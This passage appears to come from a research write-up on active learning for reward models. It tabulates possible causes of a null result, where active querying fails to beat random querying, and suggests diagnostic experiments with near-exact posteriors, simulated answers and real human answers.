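| Main cause of the null result | Near-exact posterior, one question at a time | Poor posterior, one question at a time | Near-exact posterior, large batches scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor posterior | Beats random | Little or no advantage | Beats random |
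| Redundant batches | Beats random | Beats random | Little or no advantage |
| Random pairs already informative | About equal to random | No better than random | No better than random |

The first column should come first, because it directly measures the advantage of active querying over random querying. If even the near-exact posterior barely beats random querying, a defence would have little advantage to protect in that pool. Gleave and Irving suggest another way to estimate the largest possible advantage: pick the labels that most improve held-out accuracy, using answers that a real system would not yet have.

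The experimenter should then repeat the test with real human answers. If active querying with the near-exact posterior beats random querying on simulated answers but not on real ones, the model of how people answer is probably wrong. A fully fine-tuned reward model would be a harder test, because its features change during training and there is no near-exact posterior for comparison.
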